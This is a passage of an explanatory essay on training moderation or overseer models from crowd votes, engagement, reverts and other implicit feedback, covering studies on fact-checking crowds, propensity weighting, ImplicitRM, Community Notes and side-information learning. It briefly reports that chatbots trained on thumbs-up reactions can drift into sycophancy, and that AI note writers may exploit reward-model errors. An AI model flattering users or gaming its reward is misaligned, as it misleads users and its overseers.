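Fact-checking is a fairer test of a crowd's judgment, because whether a story is true doesn't depend on a community's customs. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. Then 1,128 Americans from an online labour market rated 20 articles each after reading only the headline and first sentence. Half of these raters could also see which site had published the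 article.

The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. When people could see the publisher, the ratings of a politically balanced group of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and those of a group of 22 at 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude that a fairly small crowd can approximate professional judgment.

This comparison flatters the crowd a little, because an average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than any one of them. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with the others as well as they agreed among themselves, their ratings would correlate with the average of the three at

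0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3) ≈ 0.72

The group of 22 falls somewhat short of that. It still did very well for people who had read two lines of each article.

Allen and colleagues also measured how often a crowd of 26 would rate a random true article above a random one that wasn't true. The crowd did so at least 90% of the time when the three fact-checkers had agreed, and 74% to 78% of the time when they hadn't. It matched the fact-checkers equally well on political and non-political news. The fact-checkers agreed with each other less about politics, with a correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.69 for non-political news, so the crowd came closer to their level of agreement on politics, even though one might expect it to do worse there.

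Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular news stories from ordinary people and professional fact-checkers, all within 72 hours of publication. Machine learning made better use of the crowd's answers than simple rules such as taking the most common answer, but neither matched the professionals. Crowds did best when the researchers kept only people with high political knowledge.

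The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. When Allen and colleagues had their crowd sort articles into true and not true, it was right about 83% of the time where the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% where they weren't. One could fairly call that close to professional judgment or not good enough to replace it. Timing may also have mattered, because Godel and colleagues collected ratings before fact-checkers could publish corrections. A platform that has to act on the first day should probably give more weight to the less favourable study.

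Both crowds differ from the voters on a forum. The researchers chose who rated which story, so people could not band together to rate down an article they disliked, and the raters had to consider whether the story was accurate. An owner who wants similar results could ask randomly chosen readers a specific question about a comment, such as whether it insults someone. Their answers may be more useful than another thousand ordinary votes.

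### When engagement points the wrong way

Clicks and time spent are not judgments. If readers left when a discussion turned nasty, engagement would at least fall as toxicity rose. Jigsaw assumes they do leave when it defines a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues call this assumption contested, partly because of a large field experiment.

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. The extension recorded what everyone saw for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group without telling them. It hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that would have appeared in their browsers.

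People in this group spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9.2%, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media. Their own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. A platform that judged its moderation by time spent would have counted these results as a failure.

The experiment had no comparison group with a random 7% of posts hidden, so some of the drop might have come from people having less to read. But a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people suggests that the toxicity itself mattered. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, although doing so took time and earned them nothing. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports another large experiment in which users also viewed fewer posts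 when they saw less toxic content.

Across all three platforms, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' combined measure of engagement fell by a modest 0.054 standard deviations, so most engagement clearly has other causes. It also isn't obvious that seeing the toxic posts left people worse off. There was some evidence that they wanted more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones, but not to read merely profane posts, which they found more entertaining than the neutral versions. A moderator who hides hatred but allows swearing would need to test engagement separately for each.

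*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

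Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets were also 0.75 standard deviations angrier. An owner who looked only at the overall result would conclude that engagement was a weak but harmless guide to what people want, and would miss that it was misleading for political tweets.

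Asking users what they want doesn't reproduce a moderator's verdict either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by the users' answers, the new selection contained less political hostility, but nearly all of the reduction was in hostility towards the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and an even-handed moderator would want fewer of those too.

Different kinds of engagement can also point in different directions. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked American users of X, formerly Twitter, about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others. They then used a language model to find which values appeared in the posts those people engaged with:

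| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People seem to like and repost what they agree with, and to reply partly to argue. This matters because X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The figures for replies are shaky, though, because only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 engagements Epstein and colleagues recorded were replies.

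### Using a signal that points the wrong way

Engagement can still be useful to an overseer model. In the forum's formula, even a reader who reliably upvotes bad posts is informative, and the same is true of replies. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which toxic conversations on Twitter produced larger, wider and deeper reply trees. A platform that ranks posts by replies would promote such conversations, but a moderator's model could use the shape of the tree to find them.

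The relation between votes or engagement and comment quality must stay the same, or change in a way the model can detect. Suppose the forum has 1,000 comments, half in threads about politics and half in threads about bicycle repairs. Bad comments in the politics threads start arguments, while those in the repair threads are mostly spam, which everyone ignores.

| | Bad comments among those with many replies | Bad comments among those with few replies |
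|---|---|---|
| Politics | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Repairs | 0 of 100 (0%) | 60 of 400 (15%) |
| Both | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

Taken together, replies appear to carry no information. Within each topic they carry a good deal, and a model can use them if it also knows the topic:

p = σ(b + w₁v + w₂t + w₃vt)

Here v is 1 for a comment with many replies, t is 1 for a politics thread, and the last term lets the effect of replies change sign between topics. Testing by topic can therefore show that a proxy is useful even if it looks worthless overall, or that it is less useful than it looks.

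A change over time is more dangerous, because only new rulings can reveal it. If the repair threads filled up with quarrels instead of spam, the old weights would still count a long argument there as a sign of quality. There is little evidence on how long such relations last. Koshy and colleagues surveyed their community once, and Milli and colleagues studied a single period of just over two weeks. Epstein and colleagues repeated one of their measurements, the correlation between users' values and the values that X's ranking promoted. For Democrats it moved from −0.23 to −0.20. For Republicans it moved from −0.04 to 0.04, so the sign of a weak relation may change.

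The owner also needs to know whether votes add information that the text lacks. Crowds can clearly judge some things well, but the studies of Reddit users and fact-checkers didn't test whether crowd judgments would improve a good text model. The owner can use the rulings already collected to train one model on the text and another on the text and votes, then compare them on rulings neither has seen. If the votes mostly help with comments the text model already gets right, they aren't worth the added risk of manipulation.

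### Wikipedia's move from hand labels to reverts

Wikipedia has gone further than most sites in replacing human labels with records of what editors do. Its older system, ORES, helps volunteers find harmful edits. The main ORES models learned from edits that volunteers had labelled by hand as damaging or not, and as made in good faith or not. The newer Revert Risk models predict whether another editor will undo an edit, and Wikipedia records these reverts automatically.

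Coverage was one reason for the change. Chris (2023), who worked on the models at the Wikimedia Foundation, wrote that years of building a separate model for each wiki had covered only about 33 of 330. A model that works in any language could serve all of them. In the same mailing-list discussion, the engineer Luca Toscano said that most of the hand-labelled models had been trained on years-old data and never retrained. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* describes a later effort to bring Revert Risk to wikis that never had the older models.

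The raw record of reverts would mislead a model, however. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, trained a model on edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022. They found that "edit wars", in which editors repeatedly undo each other, were a strong source of noise. When a vandal restores a change that someone has removed, the removal counts as a reverted edit, even though it was an attempt to repair the article. Trokhymovych and colleagues therefore dropped any reverting edit that the next edit undid.

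They also worried about bias against people who edit without an account, since such bias can drive newcomers away. They trained one version only on anonymous edits, so it couldn't learn to treat anonymity as suspicious. They report that their system was more accurate than ORES and less biased against some groups of contributors.

Trokhymovych and colleagues measured that accuracy by testing the models on edits from the following week, with the right answer being whether someone had reverted the edit. This test favours a model trained to predict reverts over one trained to predict damage. The documentation for Revert Risk makes a similar comparison. *Wikibench* (2024) instead had Wikipedia editors build a set of labelled edits together, then used those labels to compare the two systems.

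Aaron Halfaker, who had led the development of ORES, objected to the change in the mailing-list discussion that Chris joined. He argued that a revert is a poor signal of damage and that the older models could separate deliberate vandalism from honest mistakes, which a patroller may want to handle more gently. In his preliminary results, Revert Risk also did significantly worse than the older models for patrolling English Wikipedia. Toscano replied that everyone who had moved their tools to the new model was happy with it and that nobody had asked to switch back.

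Halfaker was defending his own system, and satisfied users can't easily see what a model misses, so neither argument settles the matter. For a wiki that never had hand labels, the only alternative to a model trained on reverts was no model, so Revert Risk is very probably an improvement. English Wikipedia had a hand-labelled model, and the switch may have lost some accuracy as well as the distinction between vandalism and mistakes. Wikimedia kept the older models available but stopped developing them, so they will become more out of date. Testing the models on a few hundred fresh labels from each large wiki would show which one patrollers should use, and would take much less work than training a new hand-labelled model.

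### When 90% agreement is not enough

Suppose the forum's owner runs the test and finds that readers' votes agree with the moderator 90% of the time. That sounds good enough to let votes decide. Here is how it could look in a week of 10,000 comments:

| | Moderator would hide | Moderator would keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers mostly downvote | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Readers don't | 400 | 8,900 | 9,300 |
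| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The votes and the moderator agree on 100 + 8,900 comments, which is 90%. But readers downvoted only 100 of the 500 bad comments, a recall of 20%, and 600 of the 700 comments they downvoted were fine. The forum would agree with the moderator more often if it hid nothing, and Cohen's κ is only about 0.12.

The votes are still somewhat useful. Readers downvoted 20% of the bad comments and 6.3% of the good ones, so a downvote roughly triples the odds that a comment is bad. A moderator who read the downvoted comments first would find that one in seven was bad, compared with one in twenty among all comments.

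Breaking the figures down by severity could change the conclusion again. Suppose 90 of the 500 bad comments were blatant abuse, and readers downvoted 80 of those. They would then have downvoted only 20 of the other 410. Votes would catch about 89% of the blatant abuse, which a text model would probably catch anyway, but only about 5% of the subtler comments, where the owner most needs help.

Checking only the downvoted comments wouldn't reveal the 400 misses. A random sample of 400 comments from the whole week would contain about 20 bad ones. If readers had downvoted four of them, the estimated recall would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%.

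## Correcting the biases of implicit feedback

Even if readers and the moderator agreed about every comment, the vote record could still mislead the model. Some readers don't scroll far enough to see a comment. Others like it but don't bother to vote, or upvote it because it already has many upvotes. An owner who knows how these distortions arise can correct some of them, but the corrected votes still reflect readers' opinions rather than the moderator's.

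### Position bias

People click on the top search result more than on the fifth, partly because it is better and partly because they see it first. *Position bias* is the part that comes from seeing it first. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, use a simple model of it:

P(click) = P(user looks at that position) × P(result is relevant)

Suppose 10% of searchers click a result when it appears at the top of the page and 4% when it appears third. The result is equally relevant in both places, so searchers must look at the third position 40% as often as the first. A search engine can repeat this comparison for many results, because the same result often appears at different positions. Hager and colleagues estimated this position bias in four ways from the logs of the Chinese search engine Baidu, and all four showed a similar steep decline down the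 page.

A forum that puts its highest-rated comments first has the same problem, because those comments then collect most of the new votes. Its owner could measure the effect by putting a few comments in random positions.

### Missing negatives and uneven propensity

Copying a chatbot's answer is a fairly good sign that the user found it useful, but not copying it is much weaker evidence that they didn't, because many satisfied users only read the answer. Clicks, copies and shares therefore provide positive examples but no definite negative ones, and a model that treats every uncopied answer as bad learns from many good answers mislabeled as bad.

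The *propensity*, the probability that a person gives feedback on an item at all, varies from one kind of item to another. As Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, users may copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a reply in open conversation, however much they like it. A model trained on raw copies could therefore learn little more than that factual answers are better than conversation. If users copied the same share of good answers of every kind, the model's scores would be too low by a constant factor, but it would still put the better answers first.

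### Herding

Votes also influence later votes. This is hard to see in ordinary records, because a comment with many early upvotes may collect more simply because it is good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated the two explanations by randomly raising or lowering the starting ratings of comments on a social news site.

Raising a comment's starting rating made users 32% more likely to rate it positively and increased final ratings by 25% on average. Lowering it had no lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some users followed the negative rating while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. The size of the positive effect depended on the topic and on whether users saw the opinions of friends or enemies.

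A false rating could affect later votes by changing people's opinions or by attracting different voters. Taylor reports little evidence that the manipulation attracted different kinds of people, though it did attract more people. Users within the same group also gave a larger share of upvotes, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

The forum's formula is therefore wrong to count forty upvotes as forty independent judgments. False downvotes seem to do less lasting damage than false upvotes, which helps a little because the owner mainly wants to find comments to hide. But the experiment covered one site, whose users tended to upvote anyway. It is safer to hide the score until a reader has voted.

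### Hidden comments collect no votes

When the model hides a comment, readers can no longer vote on it, so the vote record covers only the comments the model allowed. This is a form of *censoring*. Suppose the model wrongly learns that comments about electric-bike batteries are spam. It hides them all, so no reader can upvote one, and the next version of the model has no votes to correct the mistake.

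The owner could leave up a random 10% of the comments the model would hide, apart from blatant abuse, and count each vote on them ten times. On the example forum, which hides 600 comments a week, this would leave up 60 extra comments, about 40 of them bad given the model's precision of 67%. Showing readers that many bad comments is a serious drawback when it may yield only a few votes.

The moderator can read hidden comments, so explicit labels don't have this problem. When the site can't ask the moderator for rulings, it has to show some of the comments it would otherwise hide, because no statistical correction can recover votes that nobody had a chance to cast.

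### Four biases in reactions to chatbots

At Meta, Nie and colleagues built models to predict whether users of chat characters would give a thumbs-up or continue the chat. They found four biases that made these predictions unsuitable for training a chatbot directly, even though the models' scores correlated highly in a small study with those of the model trained on annotators' comparisons.

Users often didn't react to an early clarifying question but gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. The model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions, even when a question had made the good answer possible. Weighting by propensity doesn't fully solve this, because some of the credit belongs to an earlier reply. The company would have to divide credit for the thumbs-up among the replies that led to it, and any rule for doing so would be partly guesswork.

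Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. A model trained on these reactions can learn to treat a pleasant farewell as a good reply. Nie and colleagues connect this to the excessive flattery and agreement (sycophancy) that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied between uses, such as romantic role play and image generation. Suppose two uses have the same number of reactions, but nine in ten are positive in one and five in ten in the other. A model that scores replies only by use would rank a reply with a thumbs-up above one with a thumbs-down about 74% of the time, counting ties as half. The company can detect this by testing the model separately within each use, where such a model would score 50%.

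Finally, the models relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. Someone who has enjoyed the last ten replies may give the eleventh a thumbs-up even if it is mediocre. Randomly choosing between two candidate replies at the same point in many similar conversations would allow a fairer comparison, because the users' earlier moods would balance out.

### Weighting feedback by propensity

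Wang and colleagues write the relation between satisfaction and feedback as

Y = Y* × T

Y is 1 if the user copies the reply, Y* is 1 if the user is pleased with it, and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act. The user copies the reply only when both Y* and T are 1. To set aside the question of validity, we assume that users are the overseer, so Y* is the verdict the model should predict.

For replies of kind x, let s(x) be the share of users who are pleased and e(x) the share of pleased users who copy the reply. Then

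P(Y = 1 | x) = s(x) × e(x)

*Inverse-propensity weighting* divides each copy by e(x), so the average of Y/e(x) is

s(x) × e(x) / e(x) = s(x)

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 factual answers and 100 conversational replies, and users are pleased with 40 of each. They copy half of the factual answers that please them, but only 5% of the conversational replies that do. On average, the log then contains 20 copies of factual answers and 2 of conversational replies. Counting each copy of a factual answer twice and each copy of a conversational reply 20 times gives the correct total of 40 pleased users for each type.

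To train a model this way, the company replaces the unknown Y* in the usual loss with Y/e(x). If p is the model's estimate that the user is pleased, the loss for one reply is

−(Y/e) log p − (1 − Y/e) log(1 − p)

An uncopied reply counts as one negative example, while a copied conversational reply counts as 20 positives and minus 19 negatives. For each pleased user who copies such a reply, about 19 equally pleased users don't. The loss already includes those 19 as negatives, so the negative weight cancels them.

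The correction is right on average but can be very noisy, because the estimate depends heavily on a few copies. If 40% of users are pleased and 5% of those copy, estimating satisfaction from weighted copies takes about 33 times as many replies as asking the users directly. If half of the pleased users copy, it takes fewer than three times as many. A small forum, unlike a large platform, probably doesn't have enough replies.

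A common remedy is *clipping*, which sets a minimum for the propensity so that no single click or copy gets too much weight. Hager and colleagues used a minimum of 0.1. In the example above, that minimum would reduce the weight of each copied conversational reply from 20 to 10 and lower the estimate of satisfaction to 20%, half the true figure. Clipping makes the estimates steadier, but it brings back some of the bias against items that rarely get feedback.

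### What feedback alone cannot separate

All of this assumes that the company knows e(x), but the log shows only the product of satisfaction and propensity. If users copy 20% of replies, any of these explanations fits:

| Users who are pleased | Pleased users who copy | Copy rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% |

The chatbot is poor in the top row and good in the bottom one. More data won't show which row is right, because a million more replies would only confirm that the copy rate is 20%. This is an *identification problem*, which means different explanations predict exactly the same data.

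Search engines avoid part of this problem because moving a result changes how many people look at it without changing its relevance. A chatbot company could do something similar by making the copy button more prominent for a random half of its users. But such comparisons give only ratios. If the same result has a click rate of 10% at the top and 4% in third place, everyone may be looking at the top position and 10% finding the result relevant, or half may be looking and 20% of them finding it relevant. The ratio is enough for ranking results, but not for setting a threshold such as the forum's 0.75.

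The company can estimate the propensity from a few explicit labels. It picks 100 replies at random and asks the users who received them whether they were pleased. If 40 say yes, the 95% confidence interval for satisfaction is about 31% to 50%, which rules out the top and bottom rows. Dividing the 20% copy rate by the 40% satisfaction rate gives a propensity of 50%, with a range of roughly 40% to 65%. The company can then apply that propensity to millions of unlabelled replies of the same kind.

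The company also has to get responses from nearly everyone it picks. If it uses only the people who choose to respond to a pop-up, the sample could again be biased, because pleased users may be more or less willing to respond than other users. It also needs separate samples for factual answers and conversation, because one average propensity for both would be wrong for each.

The result can also go out of date. Suppose the copy rate falls to 10% after a redesign of the app. Users may be less satisfied, or the copy button may be harder to find. Finding out which would take another small sample of labels, because the old ones predate the redesign.

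### ImplicitRM

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, tries to learn satisfaction and propensity from the copies alone. It sorts replies into four groups, according to whether the user was pleased and whether they were disposed to act. Every copied reply belongs to the group where both are true. An uncopied reply could belong to any of the other three, so the method estimates a probability for each:

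1. Two small neural networks read a numerical summary of the prompt and reply. One estimates the probability that the user is pleased, and the other the probability that they act.
2. From these estimates, the method calculates the probability that each uncopied reply belongs to each group.
3. It trains both networks with these probabilities as partial labels. A reply with a 25% chance of having pleased the user counts as a quarter of a positive example and three quarters of a negative one.
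4. It repeats the process with the updated networks.

Wang and colleagues prove that the training loss for satisfaction is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. But the true probabilities depend on how the copy rate divides into satisfaction and propensity. For a 20% copy rate, two of the earlier explanations give very different results:

| An uncopied reply | 40% pleased, half of them copy | 25% pleased, 80% of them copy |
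|---|---|---|
| User was pleased but did not act | 25% | 6% |
| User was displeased but disposed to act | 37.5% | 75% |
| User was displeased and not disposed to act | 37.5% | 19% |

The theorem therefore assumes that the method has solved the identification problem. It shows that correct group probabilities lead to a correct loss, but not that the method will find them.

The equations also treat the two networks alike, so swapping satisfaction and propensity would fit the copy data equally well. If both networks started with the same estimates, training would keep them equal, and for a 20% copy rate they would settle at √0.20, or about 45% each. In practice the networks presumably start from different random values. We still can't tell from the copy data which one represents satisfaction, but we could with a few explicit labels.

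The experiments look better than this argument would suggest. Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with explicit judgments of AI replies, and measured how much of the variation in the true labels the model's scores explained (R², where 1 is perfect):

| Dataset | Uncopied treated as bad | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
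| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

A small Qwen model trained with the ImplicitRM reward model responded safely to 93% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of attempts to obtain harmful content. The same model trained with the reward model that treated uncopied replies as bad responded safely to 84%.

However, Wang and colleagues simulated the feedback in these tests from the explicit labels, so no real user copied anything. Simulated users always acted if the label was positive and acted half the time if it was negative. This difference did not affect the copies, because a displeased user never copies. The researchers then removed or restored positive feedback at random to reach a chosen overall rate.

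In the simulation as described, every pleased user had the same chance of copying a reply, whatever it was about. The copy rate was therefore proportional to satisfaction, and the method mainly had to correct for scores that were all too low. That correction is useful, and the advantage over the simplest method was largest when few pleased users left feedback. But the simulation leaves out the difference between factual answers and conversation, which the method was designed to handle.

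Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that ImplicitRM is limited by treating every copy as a sign that the user was pleased. Users also copy replies to complain about them or to check them elsewhere. A convincing test would use copy data from real users, with explicit labels for a random sample of the same replies.

### Testing click corrections on Baidu

Search researchers have run a test of this kind using data from Baidu, which released logs of 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, along with experts' ratings of results for about 7,000 queries. The dataset's makers found that correcting for click bias gave no clear benefit overall. This is weak evidence, because their tests used position-bias values from a software library instead of measuring them on Baidu, and a random ordering scored higher than all their models.

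Hager and colleagues cleaned the data, measured the position bias and ran the comparison again. Their main score adds up the experts' ratings of the top ten results and gives the higher positions more weight. They trained small models on fixed summaries of the text, and also trained whole language models from scratch. Some learned to predict each click separately, while others compared all the results on a page:

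| Model | Clicks taken at face value | Inverse-propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Small, one result at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Small, whole page at once | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Language model, one result at a time | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Language model, whole page at once | 8.48 | 7.45 |

A random ordering scored 6.69. Other corrections sometimes did slightly better than weighting, but none helped consistently. BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s that doesn't use clicks, scored 9.54, higher than every model trained on clicks.

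Wherever Hager and colleagues measured click prediction, the corrected models predicted clicks better than the uncorrected ones, so they had apparently captured the position bias. But they didn't match the experts' judgments any better. A company that tested its correction only on more click data would have thought it had succeeded.

One likely reason is censoring. The models were trained on results that Baidu had placed in the top ten, while the experts also rated much weaker candidates from the top 1,000. Users never saw those weaker candidates, so the click data did little to train the models to recognise them. Word matching may be especially good at identifying weak candidates, which would help explain BM25's high score.

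Users and experts may also have wanted different things from a page. A person searching for something they can act on may judge a page differently from an annotator who sees only the query and the page.

Hager and colleagues stress that their results apply to one dataset and that they corrected only for position, so the results don't show that click corrections are useless. But earlier studies had mostly tested these methods on simulated clicks, where they worked well, and ImplicitRM's evidence also comes from simulated feedback. Until someone tests it on real feedback, its advantage over simpler methods should be considered provisional.

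### How Community Notes handles viewpoint

On X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers choose which notes to rate. This system, Community Notes, began as Birdwatch when X was still Twitter. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which contributors tended to rate notes from the opposing political side and skip those from their own. A simple count of "helpful" ratings would therefore depend heavily on who chose to rate each note.

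To correct for this, Wojcik and colleagues predict the rating that user u gives to note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm learns from the ratings without data on anyone's politics. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's own helpfulness. In the 2022 version, X showed a note as helpful if i_n was at least 0.40.

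Suppose μ + i_u is 0.3 for every rater, and raters belong to two camps with f_u equal to +1 and −1. Leaving aside the penalties used in fitting, two notes might come out like this:

| | Balanced note | Partisan note |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the + camp | 80% | 90% |
| Helpful ratings from the − camp | 80% | 10% |
| Viewpoint, f_n | 0 | 0.4 |
| Helpfulness, i_n | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If 90 of the partisan note's 100 raters come from the friendly camp, it gets 82 helpful ratings, while the balanced note gets 80 from its 100 raters. A simple count would rank the partisan note first, but the formula shows only the balanced one.

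If only one camp has rated a note, the identification problem returns, because the ratings can't show whether the note is helpful or merely agreeable to that camp. The algorithm handles this by penalising large values of i_n five times as heavily as large values of the viewpoint factors. If raters with f_u = 1 rate a note 0.6 above what their generosity predicts, the formula assigns about 0.1 to helpfulness and 0.5 to viewpoint. This split reflects a cautious choice of penalty, not evidence about the note. Wojcik and colleagues made that choice because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

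The algorithm also includes a precaution against herding. It drops raters who too often disagree with the eventual outcome, but it counts only the ratings they made before a note had a published status. Raters therefore can't earn a good record by copying a result that is already public.

In a survey experiment in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by this method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a simple supermajority of ratings. The comparison is probably biased towards the new method, because Wojcik and colleagues used the same survey to select it from several candidates. In a later survey the reduction was 26%, although that survey included some notes that fell below the threshold for publication.

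X still uses this basic formula on about three million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). That analysis shows that the penalty on i_n now works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose ratings would eventually bring it to 0.50 therefore needs about 36 ratings to reach 0.40. The penalty protects against a handful of friendly raters, but it also holds back good notes that few people have seen.

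Notes written by AI may suffer from this. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13% of notes from a language model reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of human notes. But only 1.1% of the AI notes reached "not helpful" status, compared with 4.1% of the human ones. The AI notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which would keep both of their percentages low, so the comparison doesn't show that people liked them less.

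The formula also corrects only for the disagreements it can represent. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that X still places every rater and note on a single scale. If raters also disagree about something else, such as whether to trust official sources, a note could get support from both political sides but from only one side of that second disagreement. The formula might count some of this one-sided support as general helpfulness.

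### Training note writers on the ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several universities and X, proposes using the ratings to train AI note writers. Both people and language models would write notes, but only people would rate them. A reward model would learn to predict how various types of users would rate a new note. The formula would turn those predicted ratings into an expected i_n, and the language model would be trained to increase it.

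Predicting individual ratings first has an advantage over predicting the final score directly when most of the real ratings come from one camp, because the reward model can still estimate what the other camp would think and give it equal weight. But its estimates for a camp that rarely rates notes on a topic will rest on little evidence, and training will push the note writer to exploit any errors in them. Li and colleagues also worry that note writers would settle on a bland, inoffensive style, and that large numbers of AI notes would leave too few human raters for each one.

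X has since put much of this into practice. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes AI writers that use community ratings in their training and as input. Human raters still decide which notes appear. The AI writers supported an 86% growth in helpful notes shown broadly on X, and most of their successful notes were on posts where no human had proposed a note. The growth figure covers AI writers in general, so it doesn't show how much the training on ratings contributed.

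X also uses models to focus ratings on the notes most likely to succeed, which saves raters' time. This is sensible when raters are scarce, but it can bring back censoring. If a model wrongly gives a good note a low score and raters never see it, no rating will correct the mistake. X could check for this by sending raters a small random share of the notes the models would have dropped.

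## Training on a few labels and many proxy signals

Votes corrected for position, herding and propensity still measure what readers think. The owner can use a few of the moderator's rulings to correct them further, so that they predict what the moderator thinks. This can work even if the moderator rules on only one comment in a hundred, as long as the owner picks those comments at random.

### Learning from side information

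Christiano described the method in a February 2016 post on learning from side information. On the forum, votes are side information. They help indicate whether a comment was bad, but they arrive too late to help decide whether to display it. A model that needs votes as input can't judge a new comment, but votes on old comments can help train a model that reads only the text.

Let x be a comment, z the votes it received and y the moderator's ruling, 1 for "hide" and 0 for "keep". The method has four steps:

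1. The moderator rules on a random fraction ε of comments.
2. A first model, g(x, z), learns from those rulings to predict y from the comment and its votes.
3. Every comment gets a training target. Without a ruling, the target is g. With a ruling, it is g + (y − g)/ε.
4. The final model, f(x), learns to predict the targets from the comment alone.

Suppose ε is 1%, and g gives a score of 0.7 to a comment that the moderator would hide. If the moderator doesn't rule on it, its target is 0.7. If the moderator does, the target is 0.7 + 0.3/0.01, or 30.7. A target of 30.7 looks absurd for a quantity between 0 and 1, but the average over the random choice of comments is

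0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 30.7 = 1

which is the moderator's verdict. The same holds for any value of g, because the correction appears with probability ε and the formula divides it by ε. If f minimises squared error and has enough data, it therefore learns the moderator's standard even when g is badly wrong. Unlike the propensity to copy a chatbot's reply, which Wang and colleagues had to estimate for ImplicitRM, ε is a number that the owner sets.

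The price is noise. For a given comment, the variance of the target is

(y − g)² × (1 − ε)/ε

In the example, the standard deviation is about 3. If the moderator ruled on one comment in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, it would be about 9.5. Better proxies reduce the noise by bringing g closer to y. Without any proxy, g would be 0, so the target would be 100 for one in a hundred comments like this one and 0 for the rest, and the standard deviation would be about 10.

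Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, apply the same correction to the training loss, so it also works for models that don't use squared error. They train on

average loss on all items, using proxy labels
+ average loss on labelled items, using true labels
− average loss on labelled items, using proxy labels

If the proxy labels are perfect, the last two terms cancel and the model learns from the whole pool. If they are useless, the first and last terms cancel on average, which leaves ordinary training on the true labels.

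The usual alternative is to mix both kinds of label. Suppose the moderator would hide 5% of comments, but the proxy labels mark 7% for hiding. Mixing 500 rulings with 100,000 proxy labels gives an estimate of 6.99%, and collecting more proxy labels moves the estimate even closer to the incorrect 7%.

### Prediction-powered inference

The same correction can help the owner measure quantities such as the share of bad comments. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed it into a general method for calculating confidence intervals from a few true labels and many machine predictions, without assuming anything about the model that makes the predictions.

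Suppose the moderator rules on 500 random comments out of 100,000 and would hide 27 of them, or 5.4%. The overseer model's scores average 7.6% on those 500 comments but only 7.0% on all 100,000. The sample therefore happened to contain slightly more suspicious comments than the forum as a whole, so 5.4% is probably a little too high. The corrected estimate is

5.4% + λ × (7.0% − 7.6%)

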